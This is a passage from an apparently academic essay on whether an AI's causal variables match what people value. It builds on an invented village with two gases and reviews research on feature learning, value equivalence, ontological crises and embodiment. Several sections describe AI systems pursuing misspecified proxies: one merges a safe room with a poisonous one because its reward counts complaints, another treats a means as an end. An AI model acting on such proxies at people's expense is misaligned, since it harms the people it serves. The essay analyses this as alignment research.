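His argument relies on the basic laws of physics being reversible, which means they never turn two different starting states into the same final state. Maxwell had imagined a tiny being, Maxwell's demon, that could watch individual molecules and sort them. Suppose the demon wants a molecule to end up in the left half of a box wherever it started. Two starting states would then lead to one position, so something else has to end up different, such as the demon's record of where it found the molecule. A demon with room for a thousand records can do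 this a thousand times before it has to clear its memory. Clearing it passes the difference on to something else and uses at least as much energy as the sorting gained.

Myrvold was more cautious in 2011, when he thought nobody had yet derived such a limit from independent physical principles without assuming a version of the second law. Wallace's derivation assumes, among other things, that a body at uniform temperature starts in the standard statistical state and that the agent has no further information about it. Given those assumptions, the argument is strong because it doesn't depend on how clever the agent is or how delicately it can act.

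An AI with much finer control than ours could therefore disagree with us about how much energy a process wastes, and could get work out of mixtures that we treat as a single substance. It still couldn't run a power station indefinitely by cooling the surrounding air.

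## When the two models must agree on what people value

An AI that can separate two kinds of argon has a finer causal model than ours, but nobody's health depends on the difference, though it might with other gases. How much the AI's model and ours must share depends on which differences people care about and on who can cause them.

Three conditions, which combine ideas from all four views, seem to be enough for the two models to agree on what people value, but this is not an established theorem.

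- **Separation.** The AI's variables don't merge states that differ in value.
- **Uniformity.** Any two actions, human or AI, that set a human macro-variable to the same value have the same effect on what people value.
- **Combination.** What the two agents know between them determines the effects of their actions taken together.

Suppose each agent is right about the effects of its own actions and can tell which value of the macro-variable the other's actions will produce. Uniformity lets each agent apply what it has learned from its own actions to the other's. Separation lets the AI express the result in terms of what people value, and combination covers cases in which both act at once. The models could still disagree if the AI set the macro-variable to a value that no person had ever produced, because people would have no experience of that value to apply.

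Which states a model must separate also depends on what they lead to. Two rooms may be equally pleasant now, although the heater in one is about to fail. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) therefore requires merged states in an exact abstraction to have the same rewards and the same chances of leading to every other group of states. For states that match only roughly, it gives a limit on how much an agent can lose in one episode by treating them as one.

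The convergence theorists explain when to expect separation. Their theorems imply that a capable agent must keep the distinctions its tests depend on but need not keep others. Uniformity comes from Woodward's test that setting a variable should have the same effect however one does it. Perspectivalists give a reason to apply this test only to actions that people and the AI can take. Combination comes from perspectival realism, since agents with partial models of one world can pool their knowledge only if the parts together determine the whole.

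### Two gases and one window

In an invented example, a village heats its rooms with stoves. When the windows are shut, carbon dioxide from the stove and people's breath builds up, along with carbon monoxide that leaks from the stove. Opening a window clears both gases. Carbon dioxide makes the air feel stuffy and gives people headaches, while carbon monoxide has no smell and can kill them. The two gases always come and go together, so the villagers speak only of stuffy and fresh air, and they know that stuffy air is dangerous.

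Then an AI has two filters that each remove one gas. In the table, a headache counts as 1 unit of harm and carbon monoxide poisoning counts as 100.

| Carbon dioxide | Carbon monoxide | How the air feels | Harm | How to bring it about | Could the villagers do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Fresh | 0 | Open the window, or run both filters | Yes |
| High | High | Stuffy | 101 | Shut the window and run no filter | Yes |
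| Low | High | Fresh | 100 | Shut the window and filter only carbon dioxide | No |
| High | Low | Stuffy | 1 | Shut the window and filter only carbon monoxide | No |

Separation holds if the AI has a sensor for each gas, because it can then tell all four states apart. If it has only a carbon dioxide sensor, it treats a harmless room and a deadly one as the same state.

Uniformity fails because opening the window and filtering out the carbon dioxide both make the air fresh, but the harm is 0 in the first case and 100 in the second. Before the AI came, the villagers' rule that fresh air is safe had always held. They can also make a less harmful mistake. If the AI filters out only the carbon monoxide, the air still feels stuffy, and they may open the window on a freezing night to avoid a headache.

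Combination holds if everyone knows that an open window clears both gases whatever the filters do. They can then work out the effect of any mixture of actions from the table.

The villagers' habits make the failure of uniformity worse. They used to open the window when the room felt stuffy, which also cleared the carbon monoxide. If an AI removes only the carbon dioxide, they no longer get the headache or notice the stuffiness, so they leave the window shut and the carbon monoxide stays in the room.

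One remedy is to restrict the AI's actions so that it always runs both filters together. It then can't make the air feel fresh without making it safe, so uniformity holds again. The villagers could also add a variable to their model by installing a carbon monoxide alarm, which would split "fresh" into two states that they could tell apart.

Uniformity can fail even when a variable doesn't summarise others. In the bathtub example, narrowing the drain and turning up the tap both raised the settled depth to 40 centimetres, but only turning up the tap changed the final outflow. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) describes three interventions that fix a bathtub's depth at the same value but affect the outflow and the pressure differently. It concludes that "set the depth" is ambiguous until we specify which of the system's equations the intervention replaces.

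### Why the arrows can still differ

The villagers' model has an arrow from the window to the air and another from the air to people's health. The model of the AI that always runs both filters has arrows from the window to each gas, from carbon dioxide to headaches, and from carbon monoxide to poisoning. The two graphs have no arrow in common, yet all three conditions hold and both models predict the same amount of harm from each action.

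Arrows in the two models can even point in opposite directions. Suppose the sealed box with two dials is in a corner of the room, and the villagers have Ruth's knobs while the AI has Karl's. Their disagreement about the arrow between the dials doesn't affect the three conditions if nothing that anyone cares about depends on either dial.

Uniformity fails if the Y dial is connected to a fan that clears the air when Y is high. When the villagers raise X by turning their knob for X1, Y rises and the fan starts, but when the AI raises X by turning its knob for X2, Y doesn't change and the air stays foul. Uniformity also fails if the fan depends on X instead, because the AI's knob for Y2 moves the X dial and the villagers' knob for Y1 doesn't. So in this box, a reversed arrow is harmless only if nothing people value depends on either of the variables it connects.

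### Grouping states by their effects

People chose "stuffy" and "fresh" because of what they could do and what they wanted. Researchers have tried to work out good groupings from data instead. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) describes a method called *causal feature learning*. It groups two detailed states of a cause together if each detailed outcome is as likely after producing one state as after producing the other. It groups two detailed outcomes together if they are equally likely whichever state of the cause is produced.

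Chalupka and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated neurons that responded to pictures. A horizontal bar made half of the neurons fire in a joint pulse 80% of the time, and a vertical bar made the same neurons fire in a steady rhythm 80% of the time. From 10,000 pictures and responses, the algorithm recovered the right four groups of pictures: those with only a horizontal bar, only a vertical bar, both or neither. It ignored the positions of the bars and a strong rhythm in the other neurons that was unrelated to the pictures.

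They prove that this is the coarsest grouping that keeps all the information about what causes what. Coarser variables can still be useful for a narrower purpose. "Has a horizontal bar", for example, is useful for predicting the pulse. But "has a vertical bar" is a bad variable for predicting it, because pictures with a vertical bar produce a pulse 80% of the time if they also contain a horizontal one and never if they don't. "Fresh air" has the same fault in the village.

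The method can save many experiments. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, except in cases of exact coincidence, states that are observed with the same outcomes also have the same effects when someone produces them. Researchers can therefore group states by observation and then run one experiment for each group. This doesn't work for states nobody has seen, and the villagers had seen only two of the four.

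Causal feature learning ignores what people want. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, argue that this leads it to merge too little in some cases and too much in others. In their invented figures, 2.6% of Marlboro smokers die before 50 and 2.6% die after 90. For smokers of other brands, both figures are 2.4%, and for non-smokers both are 0.1%. The method keeps Marlboro separate from other brands because of the tiny difference in death rates. It also merges dying before 50 with dying after 90, because the two are equally likely within each group.

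Kinney and Watson propose a pragmatic version that uses an agent's utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for the agent. It merges two outcomes only if they are equally good for the agent whatever the cause was. It merges two values of the cause if both give the agent the highest expected utility available, or if neither does. By their figures, not smoking has an expected utility of about 1,947, smoking Marlboros 1,772 and smoking other brands 1,729. Neither kind of smoking gives the highest expected utility, so the method merges them.

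The pragmatic version needs few experiments, for much the same reason as the original. Kinney and Watson compared the two methods on 10,000 simulated records of a cause and an effect, each with four values. Each method found the groups its own definition required, and the two sets of groups differed. They also analysed 13,140 records of winds and sea temperatures from the equatorial Pacific. The original method found four wind patterns with different effects. Given an agent who strongly preferred seas near 26°C, the pragmatic method singled out only an extreme form of the westerly wind that brings El Niño.

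This is a sensible way to choose a single best action, but it doesn't guarantee separation even when the utilities are ours. In the village, running both filters causes no harm, running only the carbon monoxide filter causes 1 unit of harm, and running only the carbon dioxide filter causes 100. The pragmatic rule merges the last two actions because neither is best. If there were later only enough power for one filter, an agent that had kept only the distinction between the best action and the rest couldn't tell which filter to run. A safer rule would merge actions only when their expected utilities are equal, which is how Kinney and Watson sort passive observations before they experiment.

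### When the AI's goals do the merging

The pragmatic method doesn't require the utilities to be human ones. Suppose the AI's designers reward it for reducing complaints about stuffy air. When carbon dioxide is low, nobody complains that day, whether or not there is carbon monoxide in the room, so those two states are equally good for the AI and it can merge them. Its model would then suit its purposes but fail separation as badly as a model could. More intelligence wouldn't help, because the AI would have no use for the missing distinction.

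Something similar happens when AI systems learn their own models. An agent repeatedly updates its estimate of how good a state is, using the immediate reward and the value of the states that may follow. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls two models equivalent, for a set of ways of acting and a set of value estimates, if they always produce the same updates. The paper argues that this principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a game-playing program that learned a model of its games.

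An agent with limited memory benefits from learning such a model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that models trained on this principle can leave out whatever is irrelevant to the task, and can outperform models of the same capacity trained to predict everything. If the task leaves out something people value, the model can leave it out too.

Giving the AI a wider range of goals reduces this danger. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows that adding ways of acting and value estimates shrinks the set of equivalent models until only a perfect model of the environment remains. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) finds that training an agent on diverse rewards implicitly teaches it how its environment works. An AI that sometimes had to keep people alive in closed rooms would need to track carbon monoxide. It might still let the gas build up when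 pursuing another goal, because being able to tell safe air from poisonous air doesn't determine what the AI wants.

An AI could also go wrong by assuming that people model the world with the same variables it does. According to *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), a system that infers people's goals from their behaviour, without allowing for how they simplify a problem, can get those goals badly wrong. If a villager sat reading in a room with low carbon dioxide and high carbon monoxide, an AI that thought he could distinguish all four combinations of high and low levels would conclude that he didn't mind being poisoned.

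### When each agent knows only one cause

Combining two agents' causal models can fail even if both agents are honest, careful and right about everything they have studied. In *Operationalising Relative Causal Knowledge*, Russo and Somers (2026) illustrate this with two teams of economists who study what affects earnings. One team finds that a year with a teacher who is one standard deviation better raises adult earnings by about 1.3%. The other finds that a childhood year in a county that is one standard deviation better raises them by about 0.5%. A government wants to know whether good teachers can make up for a bad neighbourhood.

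Let Z₁ be the quality of a child's teacher and Z₂ the quality of the neighbourhood, each measured so that its average is zero. X is the child's later earnings, and ε covers everything else, averaging zero. Suppose that

$$X=\alpha Z_1+\beta Z_2+\gamma Z_1Z_2+\varepsilon$$

The first team sets or compares teacher quality across children from all sorts of neighbourhoods. Since Z₂ averages zero, the terms containing it disappear, and the team finds an effect of αZ₁. The second team likewise finds an effect of βZ₂. Both teams are right, but neither has learned anything about γ.

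With the figures above, one year with a teacher one standard deviation better and a neighbourhood one standard deviation worse changes a child's earnings by 0.8 − γ percent. If γ is −0.5, good teachers help most in bad neighbourhoods, and the child gains 1.3%. If γ is 0.5, good teachers help most in good neighbourhoods, and the child gains 0.3%.

Russo and Somers prove that the problem is much more general than this equation. Their theorem has three assumptions.

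- At least one account of the joint effects fits both agents' findings.
- Each cause varies.
- Over some range of the two causes, the outcome stays random enough that small changes to its probabilities can't make any of them negative.

Infinitely many accounts then fit both findings and disagree about what happens when someone sets both causes. To see why, start with one account Q₀, which gives the probability of any set of outcomes H for each pair of causes, and change it to

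$$Q_t(H\mid z_1,z_2)=Q_0(H\mid z_1,z_2)+t\,u(z_1)\,v(z_2)\,S(H)$$

Here S moves some probability from one set of outcomes to another, so the total is still 1. The functions u and v each average zero, so the added term vanishes when either agent averages over the other's cause. For every small enough t, both agents' findings stay the same, although the joint effects change. In D'Acunto and Battiloro's terms, the agents' private knowledge doesn't determine the backbone through which they are supposed to share it.

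### A window and a fan

The same thing can happen when a person and an AI each control part of a system. Suppose the villagers still control the window, and the AI now controls an extractor fan. So far, the villagers have opened the window on a randomly chosen half of days, and the AI has run the fan on a randomly chosen half. The villagers have found that someone is poisoned on 6% of days when the window is shut and 4% when it is open. The AI has found a rate of 6% with the fan off and 4% with it on. The table gives three accounts of what happens under each combination of window and fan.

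| Window | Fan | Account A | Account B | Account C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | Off | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| Shut | On | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Open | Off | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Open | On | 3% | 6% | 0% |

Each account fits the averages that the villagers and the AI found. In A, the window and the fan each take 2 percentage points off the risk, whatever the other is doing. In B, either works well alone, but they do worse together, perhaps because the fan pulls in exhaust fumes from the street. In C, they help only if used together. If the villagers and the AI now open the window and run the fan every day, the risk could be 3% (A), 6% (B) or zero (C).

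A person's knowledge can also go out of date when the AI changes its habits. Suppose B is correct and the AI starts running the fan every day. Opening the window used to lower the average risk from 6% to 4%, but now it raises the risk from 2% to 6%, although nothing about the window has changed. The villagers' finding depended on how often the AI used its fan, whether or not they knew it had one.

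The agents can do better if they know that the effects simply add up, so that

$$X=f_1(Z_1)+f_2(Z_2)+\varepsilon$$

This rules out B and C. Russo and Somers prove that the average result of any joint action is then the sum of the two separate responses, plus a constant. In the education example, spending eighteen years in a neighbourhood that is one standard deviation worse lowers earnings by about 9%. If effects are linear and additive, raising teacher quality by about 0.54 standard deviations in each of thirteen school years would make up for that.

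Each agent has to share its whole response, meaning the effect of every setting of its own cause. A statistical summary, such as how much the outcome still varies after allowing for that cause, may not be enough. Russo and Somers give two responses, z and (z² − 1)/√2, that produce the same amount of variation when z follows a standard bell curve. The first rises steadily and the second is high at both extremes, so the summary can't show which settings are good.

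It might seem that the agents could fill the gap by watching each other. Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf (2025), in *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models*, show that this isn't always enough. They describe two systems that match on everything one could passively observe and on every experiment that sets one of two switches. If someone turns the first switch off and the second on, a light never comes on in one system, while in the other it comes on with probability p², which is a quarter when p is one half. (The switches and the light are an illustration of what the paper states in symbols.)

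Kekić and colleagues also prove that if effects are additive, the effect of a joint action can be predicted from data on single actions, even when hidden factors influence both an action and the outcome. The proof requires that each hidden factor directly affect only one of the actions, and that the data cover the same range of settings as the joint action. The result matters most when there are many controls. Ten switches have 1,024 joint settings, but an experimenter who sets one switch at a time has only twenty cases to try.

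Whether effects add up depends on the system. A filter in one house and a window in another probably won't affect each other, but two devices that move the same air may well. Chalupka and colleagues regard causes that don't interact as a strong sign of separate physical mechanisms, like the two kinds of bar that each produced their own response in the neurons. A human and an AI can also test whether their effects add up by acting together on a small scale. This is easy with one window and one fan, but harder when the AI has thousands of possible actions or when a bad combination does permanent damage.

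Some kinds of joint action don't have this problem. Russo and Somers's theorem concerns two causes of one outcome, where each agent's findings average over the other's cause. If a person's action depends only on the state the AI leaves the world in, we can often work out the result by following the steps in order. But additivity gives only the average outcome, and people who fear a rare disaster also need to know how much the outcome varies.

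### Translating old goals into a new model

An AI could start with our variables and then replace them. Suppose the villagers tell it to keep the air fresh, and it later discovers the two gases. "Fresh" isn't a variable in its new model, so it has to work out what its goal now means. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology here is an agent's model of what the world contains.

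De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one. Let φ(o | s) be the probability with which the new state s translates into the old state o, and let U(o) be the old utility. The new utility is then the average

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_o \varphi(o\mid s)\,U(o)$$

To find φ, the method also uses a second map, from the old states to the new ones. It compares each model's prediction for every action with the result of translating into the other model, predicting there and translating back. It also compares the models' predictions of what the agent will sense, again in both directions. The best pair of maps minimises the total mismatch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when something that happens was predicted to be very unlikely.

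De Blanc tries this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four squares, then discovers it has five. A simple search found a translation that matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The agent therefore still wants to be at the right-hand end, which is what we would want.

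The same method could go wrong in the village. The old model has two states, fresh and stuffy. The known actions are opening and shutting the window, and the agent senses only how the air feels. A room with low carbon dioxide and high carbon monoxide feels fresh, opening the window leads to fresh air, and shutting it leads to stuffy air. The same is true of the old state "fresh", so the translation matches the two perfectly, and the AI will give the deadly room the same utility as a safe one.

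The old actions and sensors never distinguished these two rooms. De Blanc assumes that an agent's actions and sensors stay fixed, and leaves it to others to study agents whose motors are replaced or whose time steps change length. Those changes are what make a human's available actions differ from an AI's.

It would help if the old model had also included whether people became ill. In that model, people in fresh air would be comfortable and stay well, while people in stuffy air would be uncomfortable and fall ill. No mixture of the two predicts a comfortable person who falls ill, so the mismatch for the new state would be infinite. This would show that the villagers' stated goal doesn't cover the case, though the AI still wouldn't know what to do.

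### Whether new abilities change what people value

The three conditions treat human values as fixed, but people might change their values once they can act on a new distinction. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) describes how technology changes morality by adding options. One of its examples is the mechanical ventilator, which could keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working.

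The two gases have a real counterpart in intensive care. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) explain in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* that the ventilator and other intensive care put patients in a new state, in which the heart and lungs could keep going although the brain had irreversibly failed. People had to ask whether such a patient was dead. The concept of brain death, which gained ground after a Harvard committee's report in 1968, helped justify disconnecting these patients and taking their organs for transplant. If technology can change what people think about life and death, it seems odd to judge an AI's model by the values people held before the AI arrived.

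One reply is that people often value a thing only as a means to something else. The villagers wanted fresh air because they wanted to be healthy. When they learn about carbon monoxide, they will stop trusting fresh air, but they will care about their health as much as before. Separation and uniformity should therefore apply to health.

An AI that confuses means with ends can do great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that has to wait a long time, then pass through an unpleasant stepping stone to reach a goal. Suppose the wait averages 100 steps, and the true rewards are −1 for the stepping stone and 20 for the goal. Each round trip takes 102 steps and earns 19. If the designers mistakenly give the stepping stone a reward of 1 because it leads to the goal, the agent will expect more reward from staying there for ever,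 even though its true reward there is −1 per step.

Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this sort has the same result if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. They also show that a common way of learning rewards from people's choices can cause this confusion. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may love vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy, and the method doesn't distinguish between these motives. An AI that watched the villagers open their windows could similarly mistake fresh air for something they value for its own sake.

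Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, offers a way to work out which evaluations should change after a causal discovery. He defines the value of x given y as what x adds once y is in place, u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y). His principle is that, once we fix a variable's direct effects, the value it adds shouldn't depend on anything else except perhaps its causes. The principle works only if the model includes every effect that two of its variables share. For example, someone may judge orange juice and a medicine separately until she learns that together they cause a nasty side effect.

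Shutting the window and lighting the stove both lead to a build-up of carbon monoxide, which the villagers didn't know. By Vassend's method, they need to decide how bad carbon monoxide is and then reconsider the two actions that directly lead to it. They can leave their other evaluations alone. A new causal model can therefore change many everyday judgements without changing people's basic values.

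Danaher and Sætra claim only that technology changes what people believe to be good and right, and take no position on whether it changes what actually is good and right. Someone who thinks moral truths are fixed could say that people always had reason to care about the difference between a living brain and a beating heart, and that the ventilator made them notice it.

These replies work better for fresh air than for brain death. Nobody needed to rethink the value of health to see that carbon monoxide is bad. But people who valued life had never had to say whether they meant a working brain or a working body, and medical facts alone couldn't settle the question. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel argue that such technologies are disruptive partly because they leave people uncertain about what is right. Their cases include brain death, the early pregnancy test and the contraceptive pill.

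If people haven't yet decided which states differ in value, nobody can check whether the AI's variables separate them. The AI should then represent separately any states that its new actions have made possible, even if they look equally good by existing standards. It can merge them later, but it may not be able to recover a distinction it has discarded.

The choice of words matters too. Hopster and colleagues point out that concepts can preserve values as well as change them, since people can fit a new situation into an old category. Doing so may be right, but it is a moral decision. An AI that reported the room with carbon monoxide as "fresh", or a patient without a working brain as "alive", would have made that decision for people.

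## What experiments on people and AI systems show

Ruth, Karl and the villagers are invented, so they can show only how an agent's actions might shape its causal model. To find out whether this happens, researchers could train two identical learners in the same world, take some actions away from one of them and compare the causal models they form. Nobody seems to have published that experiment. Existing studies change something related, such as how well people can control a machine or what kind of body a robot has.

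### What people learn by acting

In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), Yiu, Allen and colleagues tested whether people look for causes they can use. They drew on *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's choice of action determines what happens next. A dimmer gives more empowerment than an ordinary light switch because it offers more outcomes, while a dial that sets the brightness at random gives none.

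Eighty children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines that turned one star into another. Each machine had a big, a medium and a small slot. The researchers then asked them which machine they would keep if they had to "work to make new things". The table shows their choices and the empowerment each machine gives someone who uses its slots equally often.

| Size of the star that comes out | Empowerment | Children who kept it | Adults who kept it |
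|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0 bits | 31% | 18% |
| Matches the slot | 1.58 bits | 49% | 75% |
| Random | 0 bits | 20% | 7% |

(The paper's text gives 66.7% for the last figure, but its test statistics imply 6.67%.) Adults preferred the constant machine to the random one even though both give zero empowerment, so they also seem to value reliability when they have a job to do. When children were asked which machine to play with, their choices split almost evenly.

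The researchers also added an extra-small slot to every machine and asked for an extra-small star. The correct slot was the one on the matching machine, which 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose, compared with 33% expected from guessing. In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, one machine's slots controlled the star's size while its brightness varied at random, and the other machine did the reverse. When asked for an extra-large star, 45% of the children and 63% of the adults chose the right slot out of eight.

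So control influences which relationships people notice and extend to new cases. But everyone in these studies could drop a star into any slot. To test the effect of the range of available actions, the researchers could have let some people use only the big slot. If those people saw only their own results, they couldn't have told the matching machine from one that always makes big stars.

Older research that Yiu and colleagues review suggests that people soon learn about causes from more than their own actions. A two-year-old who watches a hand push a toy car into a block, which turns on a light, will push the car herself to get the light. If the car moves on its own, she learns to look towards the light but doesn't try pushing the car. By about four, children can work out what to do from the correlation alone. This is roughly the progression from Woodward's simplest sort of agent to his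 most advanced. So people might also learn about an AI's actions by watching, though the toddler has the advantage of having a hand like the one she watches.

Lange and Kording argue that human causal thinking fits a "niche" made up of our environment, our limits and our goals, which is a reason to expect human causal models to suit human actions. Some interventions take a lot of resources, so people try them out in their heads first. People have also designed much of their environment, which makes human assumptions about it even more useful.

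On this argument, a household robot would benefit from thinking about causes much as we do, while a program that trades in milliseconds might not. But this is an argument about what would be useful, not experimental evidence. An AI also differs from us in its limits and goals, so even if its causal model were very strange, we couldn't assume that the actions it can take were the reason.

### Same moves, different concepts

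In chess, people and AI systems can take the same actions. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, has the same legal moves as a person but plays better than anyone. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

Before it moves, AlphaZero looks ahead along many possible lines of play. The researchers took a line it preferred and a line it rejected, and compared the activity inside its network at each step. Let $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ be that activity after t moves along the preferred and rejected lines. A concept is a list of weights v, most of them zero, such that

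$$v\cdot z_t^+\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^-\quad\text{for every } t$$

Whatever v measures, the preferred line has at least as much of it throughout. (For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality goes the other way.)

The researchers kept a concept found this way only if examples of it could teach an earlier version of AlphaZero to play similar positions better, which removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games described those concepts at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did.

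Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. At first they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles, or 25%. After studying its solutions, they found its move in 24 of 51 new puzzles, or 47%. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better off.

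Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which is fair. The study had only four players, each saw different concepts, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have just encouraged the players to look for odd moves.

Still, the study shows that concepts can differ even when the available actions are the same. A grandmaster and AlphaZero can both predict exactly what any single move does to the board, but they differ in their predictions of which features of a position will matter many moves later. Schut and colleagues suspect that people have fixed ideas about which concepts apply in which positions, and that AlphaZero lacks these fixed ideas.

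The grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's plans by learning the concepts. If a plan is available only to a player who can think of it, then AlphaZero does have a larger repertoire of actions, but the grandmasters also expanded theirs by learning concepts. On that view, a larger repertoire can result from new concepts as well as lead to them.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it had not been trained on human games. This is some of the best evidence that an AI can arrive at human variables without copying them. However, AlphaZero has the same moves, rules and goal of winning as human players, and finding a concept in a network doesn't prove that the network uses it.

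### Different bodies and different controls

Most AI agents in 2026 differ from people much more than AlphaZero does in the actions they can take. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) counts a digital agent's interfaces and tools as part of its "embodiment", just as a robot's sensors and motors are part of the robot's. A software agent can change thousands of files in the time a person takes to open one, and its developers can run many copies at once.

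*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) comes closest to demonstrating that the actions available to an agent shape its model of the world. They proved that, under certain conditions, if an agent tries to maximise its empowerment, its representation of the world leaves out anything the agent can't change, unless that thing affects something the agent can change.

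Suppose a caretaker locks and unlocks a door at random. A robot that can go through the door has to keep track of the lock, because the lock affects where it can go. A robot bolted to the floor in another room should ignore the lock, because it doesn't affect anything that robot can do. The two robots would represent the same building differently because they can act in different ways.

Bastankhah and colleagues tested the theory by adding random numbers or pixels, which the agent couldn't control, to three simulated environments. The variance in the agents' representations was at least about a thousand times as large when the real state changed as when only the noise did. The effect is large, but the experiment didn't test what happens when an agent loses some of its actions. The researchers also say it is unclear whether these representations are enough to recover the full causal structure.

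By their theory, renaming the actions shouldn't matter. If a game swaps the buttons for jumping and crouching, the agent still learns to jump and crouch, and represents both versions of the game in the same way.

With real robots, however, the way engineers describe actions affects learning. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, trained more than 500 models to imitate human demonstrations and ran over 13,000 trials on real robots. A model could output joint angles or gripper positions, either as targets or as changes from the current state. The robot could make the same movements in all four formats. With one learning method, the average scores on three tasks were 69.0 for gripper targets, 89.6 for gripper changes, 77.3 for joint targets and 88.0 for joint changes.

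*Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) similarly reports that the choice of format affects how efficiently robots learn and how well their skills carry over from simulation. These findings show that two agents with the same powers may find different things easy to learn. They don't contradict the theorem about renaming, because it describes an agent that has already found the best solution. But Feng and colleagues measured how well the robots did their tasks, not what their models represented.

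Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) changed the body itself. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, they trained one network on data from robots and from people wearing cameras. Adding the human data raised the robot's success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen from 32% to 71%. It also raised the robot's accuracy at sorting eggs by colour from 57% to 78%, although only the people had demonstrated sorting. The more varied the robot data in the network's earlier training, the more its internal representations of people and robots overlapped.

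This suggests that hands and grippers needn't lead to separate models of eggs. But the researchers had already described the two kinds of movement in roughly the same format, and they left out how far each human hand was open because it was hard to measure. They also trained a single network on both bodies, and Ruth and Karl would presumably agree too if each had grown up using the other's knobs as well.

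A network can also learn a common code for actions from the changes in a video. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (2026), ordinary action labels produced a separate set of codes for each dataset, but codes inferred from video worked across different bodies. The same code made a robot's right gripper and a person's right hand both move up and to the right in generated videos. *DexLatentWorld* (2026) reports that such codes transfer between robot hands, including three that were not in the model's training data.

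*Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision* (2026) reports less encouraging results. A simple classifier could often identify from the supposedly shared codes which of two robots had acted, though it may have relied on differences between the robots' tasks. When the researchers tried the codes on a third robot arm, the arm failed every time.

Actions can look alike without giving an agent the same control. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) proposes testing this with tasks that look similar but need different movements. An AI that passed would have learned something about what each body can make happen, while one that failed might have learned only which movements look alike on video.

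Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, asked whether good robot models organise visual input according to how the robot moves. For each recorded episode, they measured the overlap between the ten other episodes that a model treated as most similar and the ten in which the robot's movements were most similar. Across 12 models, this overlap had a correlation of 0.717 with success at tasks.

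For three models that controlled two-armed robots, the correlation was 0.999 when the movements came from a two-armed robot and 0.246 when they came from a one-armed robot. Three models are far too few to show that the right way of seeing depends this much on the number of arms. For the 12 models, switching between two one-armed robots with different joints made little difference to the result.

Even if a study changed only the actions available to an agent, the agent's experiences would change too. In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026), an agent that spent more time seeking rewards had narrower experience and learned a less well-organised map of its surroundings than one that explored. Similarly, a robot that can't open doors will see fewer rooms. To find out whether its actions themselves affect its causal model, researchers would have to show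 it the other rooms, perhaps through recordings made by a robot that can open doors.

### Whether AI models are becoming alike

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow and learn from more data, whether that data is text, images or something else. If they are right, differences in how agents sense the world may matter less and less, and one might hope the same is true of differences in how they act.

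Their main evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model treated as most similar, and the ten whose captions a language model treated as most similar to that picture's caption. They then counted how many pictures were in both sets. The overlap with vision models was larger for better language models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated this test with far more pictures to choose from. The share of neighbours that matched fell from 13.5% with 1,024 pictures to 0.8% with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match a picture of a car with the only other car, but in a large one, the vision model can pick a car seen from the same angle while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

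Even 0.8% is far above chance, and agreement held steady when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that the advantage of better language models levels off among recent ones. The disagreement over details seriously limits what the hypothesis can do for us, because the villagers and their AI could also agree on broad categories such as fresh and stuffy air but differ on the distinction within "fresh" that could kill the villagers.

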